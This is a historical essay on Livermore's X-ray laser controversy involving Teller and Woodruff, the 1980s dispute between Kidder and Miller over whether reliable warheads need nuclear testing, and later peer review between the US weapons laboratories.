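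Wood's figures for energy and efficiency came from results that the laboratory soon had to correct. The instrument that measures such a laser's power sits close to a nuclear explosion, and according to the Energy Department, the laser pulse interacted strongly with it during the measurement. According to later published accounts, scientists judged the beam's brightness by the glow of beryllium reflectors, and oxygen in the reflectors added light that made the laser look brighter than it was.

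Several groups seem to have found the problem. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 1985 that the first critical review dated from August 1984, and that by summer 1985 scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and JASON had all identified serious technical problems. GAO wrote in 1986 that analysis by Livermore's own scientists had raised the questions about accuracy. Livermore briefed SDI officials on test results in June 1985 and gave them revised data at a second briefing in July. It also reconfigured some of its instruments and modified Wood's CIA briefing that summer. It is unclear whether Casey saw the new version.

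Congress learned of the problem largely from the press. Thirty members asked the Pentagon to delay the next nuclear test until Livermore had corrected the faults, according to the Los Angeles Times' *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of 'Star Wars' Laser Test*. The Pentagon saw "no reason to postpone tests", the newspaper reported in *Congressmen's Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*. The test, called Goldstone, took place on 28 December 1985 and produced some of the strongest evidence against the weapon. It showed that the beam was less bright than scientists had thought, Hecht writes. Attempts to focus the beam also failed.

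Representatives Edward Markey and Bill Green had meanwhile asked GAO to investigate the newspaper's account. Between December 1985 and April 1986, its auditors read programme documents and interviewed managers, scientists and reviewers, mostly at Livermore. They agreed with the Energy Department that the instruments had no "design flaw", but confirmed that scientists had calculated the laser's absolute power inaccurately in past tests. They could not explain the distinction in an unclassified report, so readers have to take it on trust. They also saw no reason why Goldstone should have been delayed, since scientists now understood the measurement uncertainties much better.

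The Energy Department had told Congress that no reviewer had expressed a major disagreement with Livermore's presentation of its results. GAO declined to judge such a broad statement after a limited inquiry, but said it knew of no reason to question its accuracy. GAO's auditors interviewed everyone the newspaper had named as a reviewer or critic. They were programme participants or peer reviewers, and they generally supported the programme. None doubted that the tests had produced an X-ray laser. They had found problems that the managers needed to address, and the managers had considered these problems or were doing so.

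This makes the criticism more credible, because people who wanted the programme to succeed had little reason to invent faults. It may also explain why the criticism was narrow. Los Alamos and Sandia staff had helped Livermore write the programme's 1984 plan, and both laboratories received a small share of the money for the laser. The public evidence from the time supports the claim that reviewers exposed bad measurements but left open whether better lasers might work. It is not enough to support the National Academies' later verdict that Los Alamos had shown the concept to be infeasible.

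### The resignation and the grievance

Woodruff resigned as associate director on 29 October 1985. He later wrote that by staying in the post he had been lending his technical credibility to Teller's and Wood's statements. He moved to a small intelligence unit at the laboratory. In April 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran Livermore for the government, accusing Batzel of making false statements about his departure, downgrading him to an entry-level analyst, and ordering that he be given no work that would make him visible.

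The grievance became public later that year, when a group of scientists who mostly opposed SDI released a copy it had received in the mail. Woodruff confirmed that it was genuine but called the release "totally inappropriate". The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* reports that when asked which of Teller's statements were wrong, he told a reporter, "You will never know", because the information was properly classified. The public knew that the laboratory's former head of weapons work had accused its founder of misleading the White House, but had almost no way to tell who was right.

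The university's adviser on the laboratories, James Kane, looked into the matter and called it "a valid difference of opinion" between optimists and a more conservative scientist. Blum did not consider this a formal investigation and said the university had never conducted one. She also reported that before the 1986 Reykjavik arms control summit, Woodruff had warned William Frazer, a senior vice president, that the White House was receiving biased information about SDI. Frazer acknowledged that he did not pass on the warning. The summit broke down over SDI, though there is no evidence that the X-ray laser claims decided the outcome.

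The Energy Department asked two physicists, George Dacey and John Foster, to investigate. Both had the expertise and access to judge the matter, but neither was much of an outsider. Dacey was president of Sandia, and Foster had helped set up Livermore and once directed it. In spring 1987 they found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had presented their views as individuals. Dacey thought that Batzel had acted within his authority as director, but that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had put more of his views in writing. Woodruff called the inquiry "a quick, perfunctory look-see".

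### The 1988 audit

Representative George Brown asked GAO to examine the affair in October 1987. GAO gave him a secret briefing in February 1988 and released an unclassified report to the public that July. Woodruff chose the statements he considered "overly optimistic and technically incorrect", and the auditors compared them with what the managers of the laboratory and the laser programme had told officials. They searched Livermore's files from 1981 to 1987 and interviewed the people involved, including scientists whom Woodruff or Wood had suggested.

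GAO concluded that the official statements were similar to most of those Woodruff disputed. In 1982 and again in 1983, Livermore had told a White House panel when it expected Excalibur to reach its brightness goal. The date slipped by a few years between the two presentations but stayed within the time frame Teller later gave.

The scientists who offered an opinion disagreed about whether Teller's statements to Keyworth were accurate. Most thought it conceivable, or not impossible, that Livermore could achieve Super-Excalibur within a few years, especially with considerable support. Most also thought Wood's energy claim was technically correct, given the uncorrected test results, if the energy was measured at the laser rather than the target. Some added that people could misunderstand the claim.

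The auditors used the laboratory's official statements as their standard without verifying them, and they did not try to determine whether either side was right. This method could show that Teller had departed from the laboratory's official position, but if the whole laboratory had been too optimistic, Teller would have looked reasonable.

The official line seems to have moved towards Teller's. The higher brightness goal for Super-Excalibur began to appear in official presentations shortly after his letters of December 1984. Woodruff used it when he briefed a group of senators in February 1985, though he gave no date for reaching it. Even Woodruff, the programme's main internal sceptic, seems to have been blunter inside the laboratory than outside it. A few days before the briefing, in a draft that circulated only inside Livermore, he called Super-Excalibur a very good idea but warned that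 "it is much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". In the letter he then sent to the Energy Department, he said that its physics might prove more difficult than Excalibur's.

GAO's audit also relied on documents as far as possible and did not try to establish what either side had told officials orally. Teller's claims survived in letters, but Woodruff's answers to them survived mostly in his own recollection, partly because Batzel had preferred conversations.

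### The case for Teller and Batzel

Teller's defenders can make a good case. By the time he wrote to Keyworth, Livermore had demonstrated an X-ray laser in a nuclear test, and the reviewers who later found the measurement errors did not dispute that. He hedged his forecasts about Super-Excalibur, and most of the scientists GAO asked would not call its early arrival impossible. He had also made an unlikely promise to the Navy before, of a small Polaris warhead, and Livermore delivered it. If directors had stopped people like Teller from writing to Washington until every colleague agreed, the government might never have heard of some ideas that worked.

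Wood used the figures that Livermore believed to be correct in April 1985. The leader of the laser programme told GAO that the laboratory thought it had achieved the energy and efficiency that Wood described. Earlier that month Miller, then Woodruff's deputy, had made a similar statement to the Energy Department about the number of beams that could be aimed.

A university spokesman said that Batzel, Livermore's director, held that Woodruff could say what he liked as a scientist but that only the director could speak for the laboratory. Woodruff was free to talk to Nitze and did so at length. Foster reported that Keyworth, McFarlane, Nitze and other officials did not feel misled and had heard similar presentations from other advocates of visionary technology.

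This defence works better for the 1983 letter than for the 1984 letters. Keyworth, a physicist who knew the programme, could discount Teller's optimism, but neither Nitze nor McFarlane was a physicist. Teller also went further than "not impossible" when he told Nitze that Super-Excalibur "seems likely to make X-ray lasers a really telling strategic defense technology". In February 1986 a congressional committee asked Batzel whether any quantitative data supported the claim about the Soviet missile force. He answered that "there are no data at this stage of the game which would support that". He later told GAO that no data refuted it either.

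The officials' testimony is also weak evidence, because people who have been misled may not know it or may not want to admit it. Woodruff could have met Batzel's objection to the second letter by cutting the passage on funding. The remaining text would have given Nitze a written assessment from the manager responsible for the laser to compare with Teller's.

### Who learned of the errors, and when

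Technical review caught the measurement errors, but slowly. If the newspaper's dates are right, about eleven months passed between the first critical review and the briefing with revised data. During that time Teller wrote to Nitze and McFarlane, and Wood briefed Casey. SDI officials then received the new figures within about a month of the old ones. Two members of Congress had a secret briefing the following April, but the public has never seen the figures.

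Teller's forecasts for Super-Excalibur rested mainly on theory, so better instruments could not have corrected them. To judge the forecasts, an official needed to hear from someone who understood the work and was less hopeful about it. Keyworth and Nitze heard from Woodruff within weeks, but McFarlane and Casey never did.

Physicists outside the laboratories could not fill the gap. When the American Physical Society studied directed-energy weapons, which include lasers, it planned to cover the characteristics and effects of X-ray lasers but not to evaluate pumping by nuclear explosions, according to the statement of scope reprinted in Physics Today (1987). The leading open review therefore left out the part that Teller and Woodruff were arguing about.

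The Energy Secretary, John Herrington, wanted to keep such arguments private. Visiting Livermore the week after GAO's report came out in 1988, he said that the dispute had damaged the laboratory and that opponents of SDI were exploiting the disagreement. "I think all this needs to be fought out inside the lab", he told reporters, adding that he expected Teller to win, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. But Woodruff had kept to internal channels for more than three years before the grievance leaked, and Teller was a formidable opponent inside the lab. "You cross Teller at your peril here", a veteran Livermore scientist said in the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Cut Spells 'Turning Point' for Livermore Lab*. José Fulco, a University of California physicist, noted in the American Physical Society's newsletter that an outside organization,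 not the laboratories or the university, had brought the controversy to light.

The university did ask Livermore to write a formal policy distinguishing the laboratory's official views from views its scientists expressed as individuals. Such a policy might have helped a reader such as Nitze tell whether a letter gave the laboratory's view or its writer's own, but he would not have learned from it that the responsible manager disagreed with the letter.

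In March 1989 Representative Pete Stark demanded that GAO retract its 1988 report as inaccurate, misleading and biased. A House subcommittee under John Dingell looked into allegations that GAO had "whitewashed" the affair, and Dingell accused the university and the Energy Department of obstructing its investigators, as The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reported. The university's lawyers denied any wrongdoing in a 36-page reply. GAO refused to retract the report. It told Stark that some Livermore scientists might since have changed their opinions, but that it had accurately reported what they said at the time, according to The Scientist. That answered the charge of misreporting, but not the problem of using the laboratory's own statements as the standard.

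Scientists working in the open settled other X-ray laser claims much faster. In 1972 a group at the University of Utah published evidence of an X-ray laser made with copper sulphate in gelatin. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, and excitement soon faded. In October 1984 Livermore scientists described an unclassified X-ray laser, pumped by another laser, at a physics conference where a Princeton researcher presented a rival device. Anyone in the room could compare the two sets of measurements. The Utah experiment was cheap to repeat, however, and only Livermore and Los Alamos could have repeated Livermore's nuclear tests. Without the secrecy, more scientists would have criticized the bomb-powered laser, but they could not have added many more experiments.

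By the summer of 1988 the programme faced budget cuts, and SDI had begun to favour other approaches. But underground tests of bomb-powered lasers continued until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Hecht thinks Livermore can reasonably claim to have built the first X-ray laser, although it may never publish the results.

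## The dispute over whether reliable warheads need nuclear tests

In October 1983 Jack Rosengren, of the research firm R&D Associates, published an unclassified study called *Some Little-Publicized Difficulties with a Nuclear Freeze*. He used past faults in American warheads to argue that a ban on underground nuclear tests would severely weaken the country's ability to keep its weapons reliable. He had written a secret report on the same subject the year before, but the 1983 study was public, so opponents of a test ban could cite it often.

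The weapons laboratories took the same view. Physics Today (1983) reported that Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, believed the credibility of the American deterrent "cannot be assured for long without nuclear testing". Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel (1987) wrote in *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* that such warnings had already helped to defeat President Carter's attempt to negotiate a complete test ban. A former laboratory director and two former weapon designers had written to Carter to dispute the warnings.

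Ray Kidder, a theoretical physicist at Livermore, at first did not know whether the country's warheads were robust, meaning that inspection, repair and rebuilding could keep them working without more nuclear tests. But he thought they could be and should be, as he wrote in a letter to Physics Today (Kidder, 1983). In 1986 he examined Rosengren's cases in a Livermore report, *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report*. Rosengren replied that November, and Kidder answered him in early 1987 in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*.

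In that second report, Kidder argued that the laboratories had needed no nuclear test to find or correct the faults in three of the warheads, the W56, W58 and W68. Three others, the W45, W47 and W52, had gone into service without adequate testing. He argued that none of these cases showed that a stockpile of thoroughly tested weapons would need further tests. He wanted the government to identify and deal with any warheads still in the stockpile that had not been thoroughly tested.

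### Congress asks for a dissenter

On 30 March 1987 Senator Edward Kennedy and five representatives, including Les Aspin and Edward Markey, asked Batzel to let Kidder study the secret record. They wanted to know whether past faults proved that nuclear tests were necessary, or whether the laboratories could rely on inspection, non-nuclear tests and rebuilding old warheads. Their letter listed documents for Kidder to read, including Rosengren's secret report and classified evidence that Batzel had given to a House committee. They asked for a secret report and a public one.

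The members called this an independent review, but they knew that Kidder had already analysed Rosengren's public study. Batzel agreed to the request but called it unusual. He pointed out that Kidder had no recent experience designing weapons and had never been responsible for judging whether deployed warheads were reliable. To give Congress the information he thought it needed, Batzel also asked George Miller, the head of Livermore's weapons work, for a separate analysis. Miller wrote it with his colleagues Paul Brown and Carol Alonso.

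In *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, a study for the Navy, Marsh (1993) says that Livermore released Kidder only on condition that it could submit a second report. Batzel's letter contains no such condition. Either way, each side picked an author likely to agree with it. Miller knew the warheads better than Kidder did, but he also ran the programme that would lose its most important experiments under a ban.

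Both reports appeared in October 1987. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, Kidder (1987) concluded that the existing stockpile warranted high confidence and was robust enough for the laboratories to trust rebuilt warheads without nuclear tests. He reviewed the 14 problem designs that opponents of a test ban usually cited and found that they had "little if any relevance" to keeping the 1987 stockpile reliable.

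Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*. They wrote that one third of the designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that in three quarters of these cases the laboratories had discovered the problem only because they were still testing. They thought experienced staff could keep the stockpile reliable without tests for a short time, perhaps only three to five years, before their judgement began to decline.

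### Fifteen problem designs

Miller's team listed 15 designs: nine of the 25 that Los Alamos had deployed since 1958 and six of Livermore's 16. They called one "WXX" because its identity was secret, which may be why Kidder had only 14.

Seven of the 15 designs shared a single fault. Some material in the warheads decays radioactively, and although scientists could calculate how fast, they underestimated how much the decay would weaken the explosion. When Los Alamos exploded an aged B43 bomb, it gave half the expected yield. An aged W45 from Livermore did the same, and the laboratory needed five tests to work out new yields and maintenance rules for that warhead alone. Miller's team counted this one mistake as seven problem designs, though it agreed that the laboratories had solved the problem long ago.

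Some of the other cases are also weak evidence of faults in deployed weapons. Livermore had knowingly put the W79 artillery shell into service with a simpler part than it wanted, and later tested a better version. Los Alamos caught the failure of the W80, a cruise missile warhead, just before deployment. Los Alamos had to test the B61 bomb because the designers were switching to a safer explosive. The bomb was never judged unreliable, although a later test showed that it performed less well in the cold.

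Other people repeated the fraction with a different meaning. Owens wrote in *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, that over a third of designs had "suffered reliability problems", but Miller's list also included safety problems. With several designs, scientists worried that an accident that set off the conventional explosive at one point could cause a small nuclear explosion, though a warhead with that fault might still work perfectly in war.

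Kidder and Miller's team mostly agreed about what had happened to each warhead, but they could still disagree, as they did over the W52, a warhead for an Army missile. In 1959 two accidents with the type of explosive used in the W52 killed six people at Los Alamos, so the laboratory substituted a safer explosive. The United States and the Soviet Union had suspended nuclear testing at the time, so Los Alamos relied on calculations and non-nuclear experiments. It was so confident of the result that it did not test the W52 immediately when testing resumed in 1961. The warhead entered the stockpile in April 1962. When the laboratory later tested one, the yield was too low to be of military use. Within three months Los Alamos had successfully tested a new design.

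Miller's team concluded from the W52 that experts could badly misjudge a change without a nuclear test, while Kidder concluded that nobody should deploy an inadequately tested warhead. Both lessons are sound, but only Miller's applies to a test ban under which the laboratories keep altering warheads. If they leave tested designs alone, the W52 gives little reason to expect problems.

The test suspension had prevented Livermore from designing the W47, its small Polaris warhead, to be safe against accidents, so the designers added a mechanical safety device. The device corroded, and inspectors found that in many of the sampled warheads it no longer moved fully out of the way. Those warheads would have been duds, and their number was growing. Livermore replaced the first stage and used a nuclear test to certify the new version. Ordinary inspection had found the fault, consistent with Kidder's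 argument, but his approach also required a suitable replacement.

Miller's team objected to the idea of a "thoroughly tested" weapon. The laboratories usually exploded a given design fewer than ten times over its development and service life. These tests could not cover every combination of temperature, age and handling, and in each of the 15 cases the experts had believed that the weapon was ready. The objection has some merit, because it is easy to call a warhead inadequately tested after it has failed, and Kidder needed a way to recognize such warheads beforehand.

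Without a nuclear test at its lowest operating temperature, the W80 warhead would probably have passed review, because it had succeeded in earlier nuclear tests and non-nuclear experiments at that temperature had revealed no problems. When it was finally tested cold, the first stage produced only a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to ignite the second stage. Los Alamos changed the design and tested it again successfully. In 1987 scientists still could not reproduce the failure from basic physics. By then, however, the laboratories had run similar cold tests on several other weapons, so a test ban would no longer have left them unaware of that danger.

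### The low yields of the W68 and W84

They disagreed most directly about the W68, the warhead for the Navy's Poseidon missile. During routine inspections, Livermore found that the warhead's explosive was decomposing and damaging the detonators. The laboratory rebuilt the warheads with a more stable explosive that it had already tried in a nuclear test during development. It also had to replace some other materials because their suppliers had gone out of business. A nuclear test of a rebuilt W68 then gave a lower yield than the designers had predicted, and they could not explain why.

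Kidder had written that the laboratory needed no nuclear test to find or correct this fault. Miller's team said the test was essential. Much of this disagreement is about what "needed" means. Inspectors had found the decay without a nuclear explosion, and the Navy accepted the lower yield, so the rebuilt warheads would have been usable without the test. But nobody would have known that they were weaker than planned. When the Navy asked to relax some burdensome maintenance, Livermore advised against it, partly because of the test's surprising result.

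The W84, a warhead for ground-launched cruise missiles, also gave a low yield when Livermore exploded one that had been in service for a year. Engineers had made several small changes between the last development model and the production model, and had judged each harmless. The known changes could not explain the low yield, alone or together. The test that certified the yield of the final development version had taken place only three years earlier, and Miller's team asked what might change if a factory had to make the same warhead decades later.

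The National Academies also examined such tests in a 2002 study. For about the last ten years of nuclear testing, the laboratories had exploded one stockpile weapon a year, nearly always newly produced, to check that it performed as expected. The Academies attributed the deviations from expected performance to differences in final design or manufacture and "certainly not to aging effects". This finding weakens the argument that old warheads need nuclear tests merely because they are old. It does not weaken Miller's worry about manufacture and, if anything, supports it, since the country would eventually have to make new parts.

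### Building an old warhead again

Kidder's alternative to testing depended on factories making close enough copies of proven warheads. Miller's team thought exact copies were impossible because suppliers close, safety rules forbid old materials, and workers use techniques that nobody has written down. One organic material in the W68 had to be mixed just before use, and its ingredients changed noticeably after two years even in a refrigerator, so the laboratory could not store a large supply.

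Miller's team also looked at rockets. In 1982 the US Navy hired Lockheed to rebuild motors for Britain's Polaris missiles. Factories had last made motors of that type in the 1960s, and the engineers tried to copy the originals. A replacement insulating material met the old specification but burned away faster in a full-scale firing, so they made it thicker. Aluminium forgings of nominally the same alloy cracked because the manufacturer had changed its process. The engineers succeeded, but told the team that they could not have done so without full-scale tests.

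The comparison is useful because outsiders could check it, but a missile motor may be more or less sensitive to small changes than a warhead. Kidder argued that American warheads could tolerate such changes. Marsh agreed, citing the laboratories' excellent record of predicting the yields of new designs at their first test. Miller's team attributed that record to the generous safety margins, or "fat", that designers put into the first version. The team said designers ran into trouble later, when they trimmed the device to fit a weapon or tried it in extreme conditions.

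Part of the dispute was about how accurately anyone had to know a warhead's yield. In 1990 an Energy Department study concluded that the laboratories could probably remanufacture most existing weapons, but would need nuclear tests to certify their performance. Marsh explains that to "certify" a weapon meant specifying its yield to within a small range. A warhead that gave 10 per cent less yield than intended might therefore fail certification and still destroy its target. The department had also assumed that rebuilt weapons would receive new safety features where necessary, rather than only copying the old designs.

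### Outside judgement and what the public could check

Before either report appeared, a standing committee of the University of California, which ran both design laboratories, studied the question. Professors had written to the university's president with concerns about the laboratories' role in testing. The committee's ten members, including Herbert York, who had helped found Livermore, spent many days at the laboratories, received secret briefings and read classified documents.

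According to Miller and colleagues' summary of its July 1987 report, the committee agreed that confidence in the stockpile "could not have been maintained undiminished without nuclear testing". It also found that ageing problems had become much rarer, though subtler ones still turned up, and it rejected the charge that the laboratories had deliberately designed warheads to need testing. It worried most about how to recruit and keep good staff under a test ban. Miller's team called the study much deeper than any other independent review. But the committee answered to the university that managed the laboratories, and it met with experienced weapon designers there. José Fulco and Walter Kohn, physicists at the university's Santa Barbara campus, published a reply that September.

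Readers of Kidder's public report could check much of his reasoning against Miller's public descriptions. They could count the cases that dated back to the test suspension, separate the safety problems from the reliability problems, and see that seven warheads shared one fault. They could also see that most of the 15 designs still seemed to be in service in 1987, so Kidder's claim about relevance had to depend on whether similar faults could happen again.

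Miller's team published no figure for how far the W68 and W84 fell short of their expected yields, and no outsider knew how large a shortfall each design could tolerate. Kidder was probably right about the W68 if it had lost a few per cent of its yield and could have lost much more without failing, but Miller probably was if it had come close to failing. Even Feiveson and colleagues, who supported stricter limits on testing, wrote that outside observers could hardly reach a technical conclusion from the declassified fragments of the debate. They suggested an independent review with full access.

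### Reliability and new weapons

Feiveson and colleagues could still show from public figures that reliability was a minor reason for testing. Between 1970 and 1985, the government had justified only six to eight explosions by the need to correct defects in deployed weapons, and perhaps as many again had measured how serious a defect was. Together these came to about one test a year, out of an average of 16. They proposed a treaty that would allow unlimited tests below one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and about one larger reliability test a year, of up to 15 kilotons. They thought the main issue was whether the United States should develop new kinds of nuclear weapons. The three were not neutral, since one of them, Christopher Paine, also worked for Senator Kennedy, one of the six who had chosen Kidder.

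Miller's team said openly that they wanted tests not only to keep existing warheads working, but also to modernize the stockpile, measure how well military equipment would survive a nuclear attack, and find out what the Soviet Union might invent. Someone who accepted all of Kidder's report could still have opposed a test ban for those other reasons.

How much testing the country needed depended partly on the warheads it had chosen to build. The Defense Department told designers to put safety first, then size and weight, with reliability further down the list. In 1982 it added endurance and ease of copying as desirable goals but did not rank them. Miller's team conceded that the laboratories could make warheads that relied less on nuclear tests, although these would generally be larger and heavier and might need bigger missiles.

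### From limited tests to a complete ban

In the defence act for 1989, Congress adopted Kidder's main recommendation and ordered the Energy Department to prepare for a possible test ban by strengthening inspection, keeping the materials and staff needed to rebuild existing warheads, and supporting related research. This was a modest victory for Kidder, because Miller's team also wanted preparations, though they thought these could only slow the loss of skill.

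Kidder still saw a use for nuclear tests. Three senators later asked him how many would be needed to give the remaining missile warheads modern safety features, such as insensitive high explosive. Kidder (1991), in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, estimated 11 to 13 tests, or three or four if the government upgraded only the Minuteman III. He expected a warhead with a new explosive to need testing, like any other new design.

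The 1992 law that halted testing made much the same distinction. After a nine-month pause, it allowed up to 15 tests by September 1996, with at most five in a year, to install safety features. The President could also ask for one reliability test in each yearly reporting period, but had to certify that it was vital to national security, and Congress could refuse. Marsh calls Kidder's reports and testimony the technical basis of the law, and the limit of 15 was only slightly above Kidder's estimate. The first Bush administration disagreed with the law's supporters about what a halt would achieve, and three of its senior officials told the Senate in July 1992 that countries such as Iraq and North Korea would not stop their nuclear programmes because the United States stopped testing.

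The government never carried out the tests it was allowed. In the spring of 1993 the new Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, reviewed the proposed tests, heard from the laboratory directors and from scientists who thought the tests unnecessary, and opposed them. On 3 July President Clinton extended the moratorium in a radio address. He said that the existing weapons were safe and reliable, and that more tests could bring some improvements but would undermine American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. His decision therefore rested on weighing technical benefits against diplomatic harm, which warhead designers were not especially qualified to do.

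By then the choice was between a treaty banning all nuclear explosions and one allowing small tests. JASON members examined the question with veterans of all three weapons laboratories in the 1995 study *Nuclear Testing*. This was close to the independent review with full access that Feiveson and colleagues had wanted eight years earlier. JASON found that the United States could have high confidence in the warheads it intended to keep. It thought tests with yields of up to 500 tons could teach scientists something about boosting, in which a small amount of fusion fuel strengthens the explosion of the first stage. But such tests would have to continue indefinitely to support long-term confidence, so the treaty would no longer be a complete ban.

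JASON also identified simple ways to give the warheads more margin during ordinary maintenance, and warned the laboratories against modifications, even intended improvements, that might make a tested design less reliable. The W52 and W84 are good reasons to take that warning seriously. JASON thus shared both Kidder's confidence in the existing weapons and Miller's distrust of small changes.

A week or so later, on 11 August 1995, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. He said the laboratory directors had assured him that they could maintain the deterrent without testing, given a strong stewardship programme, and that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if they lost confidence in an essential type of weapon. The laboratories' position had changed a lot since Batzel's 1983 statement, but they had been promised large sums for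 research in the meantime. The United States signed the treaty in 1996.

### Testing since the ban

In a 1997 article in Nature, Kidder criticized the programme that replaced testing. According to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder*, he wrote that the government's plans for maintaining competence had serious flaws and that it would do better to remanufacture proven weapons when necessary.

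Taken literally, Miller's forecast of trouble within three to five years has not come true. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (National Research Council, 2012) reported that the laboratories had found and resolved significant problems during the previous decade, and took this as a sign that they could maintain a safe and reliable stockpile. It also reported difficulties in keeping up buildings and staff. The laboratories' success is evidence for Kidder's side, but the people who did the work still had colleagues with test experience, and no one has checked their answers with a full-scale explosion.

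John Hopkins and David Sharp argued in 2019 that the scientific basis for judging the warheads was eroding. A reply in *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, granted that a nuclear test would certainly increase confidence, but asked how much it would harm the country's security overall. Clinton had reasoned similarly in 1993.

When President Trump called for tests in October 2025, he cited other countries' testing programmes and said the United States should test "on an equal basis". He did not point to a fault in any American warhead. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests then planned would involve no nuclear explosion, and by May 2026 he was saying the country did not need one. Brandon Williams, who now heads the NNSA, had told senators at his confirmation hearing in April 2025 that he would not advise a return to explosive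 testing.

These assurances concern the country's existing warheads, nearly all descended from designs that the laboratories tested in nuclear explosions before 1992. They don't cover the novel systems that the NNSA plans to demonstrate. Kidder defended proven designs, but whenever the senators asked him about a new one, his estimate included nuclear tests.

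## Peer review between the laboratories since 1992

By 1999 the laboratories had altered some deployed warheads in ways they would once have checked with a nuclear test. They instead reviewed the changes carefully and judged the risk acceptable, according to *FY 1999 Report* (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 1999). The report came from a panel of five private citizens whom Congress had asked to examine how the government judged its warheads. John Foster, the former Livermore director who had looked into Woodruff's complaint, chaired the panel, and George Miller was one of its advisers. The panel thought that reviewers could partly replace nuclear tests, because they too could challenge a designer's assumptions and show that the designer was wrong.

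### Dual revalidation of the W76

The laboratories began with the W76, a Los Alamos warhead for the Navy's submarine missiles, in an exercise called dual revalidation. Two teams examined the warhead separately, one from Los Alamos and one from Livermore, each with its usual Sandia partners. As in the Cold War, the two teams shared most of Sandia's component groups. Each team studied the design, the record of nuclear tests and years of inspection results, then judged whether the W76 still met its military requirements and which parts needed replacing. The Livermore team had to learn a rival's weapon in depth.

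The National Academies date the work to 1996 and 1997, but Agnew and colleagues wrote that it took about three and a half years. They calculated that the laboratories would need more than 30 years to cover the whole stockpile at that rate. The work also occupied experienced designers whom the laboratories needed elsewhere.

The panel wanted the laboratories to keep dual revalidation but do it faster. The Energy Department instead proposed "re-baselining", in which a laboratory updates its computer model of a weapon until the model reproduces old test results. The panel objected that this was too limited and lacked true peer review. The government dropped dual revalidation anyway and turned to smaller, less formal reviews that people found less cumbersome.

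In 2001 the NNSA assigned Livermore to refurbish the nuclear explosive package of the W80, the Los Alamos-designed cruise missile warhead that had failed its cold test. Livermore's designers had to go through the whole design before they could plan any changes, and Los Alamos then reviewed their work several times. This avoided one objection to dual revalidation, because the designers needed to study the warhead anyway. However, Livermore then took over responsibility for the package, so its designers were no longer outsiders.

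Foster's group, formally the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2002), asked in its last report for stronger and better-documented reviews between the laboratories. It wanted reviewers to compare possible repairs as well as look for faults. It also asked for red teams, which Congress soon made compulsory.

### The Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process

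In 2008 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore and the NNSA revived the idea of a second team in a lighter form, the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process. Congress later authorized and funded it. The process works as follows:

1. The director responsible for a warhead chooses questions about its safety, reliability and effectiveness.
2. The other design laboratory forms a team, which uses its own computer model of the warhead. The model has to reproduce the results of past tests accurately enough to be useful.
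3. The team simulates the warhead's performance with its own methods and compares the results with the military requirements.
4. The team reports directly to the director who asked.
5. That director also hears from the warhead's own design team, and draws on both views in a yearly letter about the condition of the warheads.

*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how four Livermore teams assess Los Alamos's weapons, with one team each for the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. Each team gives a preliminary report to the Los Alamos technical staff in April and to the deputy director for weapons in July, then briefs the director in August. The staff therefore have about four months to correct misunderstandings before the director hears the criticism, but they could also use that time to talk the Livermore team out of a sound objection.

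The director must sign the yearly letter by 30 September, but the Livermore teams do not deliver their written reports until December. The director therefore relies on the August briefings and whatever the laboratory's staff have passed on from the preliminary reports. The law requires the letter to summarize the teams' findings and recommendations, so any objection the teams still hold in August should also reach the Secretaries of Energy and Defense.

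The directors wanted a process without winners or losers, unlike the Reliable Replacement Warhead contest. The NNSA does not award money or contracts based on the results, so a Los Alamos designer can admit a weakness without losing a project to Livermore. The National Academies add that each team learns from the comparison, and that a second laboratory already knows the warhead if a serious problem appears.

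The arrangement has some drawbacks. A reviewer who finds a fault no longer helps win a contract, and gains mainly knowledge and professional satisfaction. The two laboratories also assess each other's weapons every year, which could make reviewers reluctant to press a doubtful point. Because the director chooses the questions, problems the director has not thought of may get less attention.

Little of this reaches the public. The director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, in a message the laboratory published, described being briefed by Livermore's teams, praised Los Alamos staff and reported having "confidently signed" the letter. Readers learned that the reviews had taken place and had not stopped the director from signing.

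### What the reviews find

The National Academies put the number of reviews at about 800 a year at each laboratory, or about three every working day. At Los Alamos and Livermore, about half of the reviews are internal, about a quarter include people from elsewhere in the weapons complex, and about a quarter bring in outsiders such as academics, military customers and British weapons scientists.

These figures are rough. Two of the laboratories counted their work on foreign weapons and nuclear forensics, but the third didn't. A review involving two laboratories presumably appears in both totals. "Review" can mean anything from a casual consultation with colleagues to a carefully managed examination of high-stakes work. Except for major reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when a review was needed, who should take part or what to do with the findings.

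The committee found only a few cases in which reviewers had forced a major change of course. One concerned the equation of state of plutonium, which relates the metal's pressure, density and temperature. Designers need it to calculate how a pit behaves. The two laboratories had worked it out in fundamentally different ways and had long disagreed. They settled some of their differences by examining closely how well each approach fitted the data. Review teams also helped when Sandia needed a cheaper way to extend the life of the B61 bomb. They looked at reusing some of the old components and found an option that saved more than $1 billion.

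Reviewers' findings did not always lead to repairs. In one case, apparently involving the igniter for a rocket motor on the B61, the reviewers' results were not solid enough to persuade the production team to pay for a full repair. The Air Force and Navy also declined some of the fixes reviewers recommended, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

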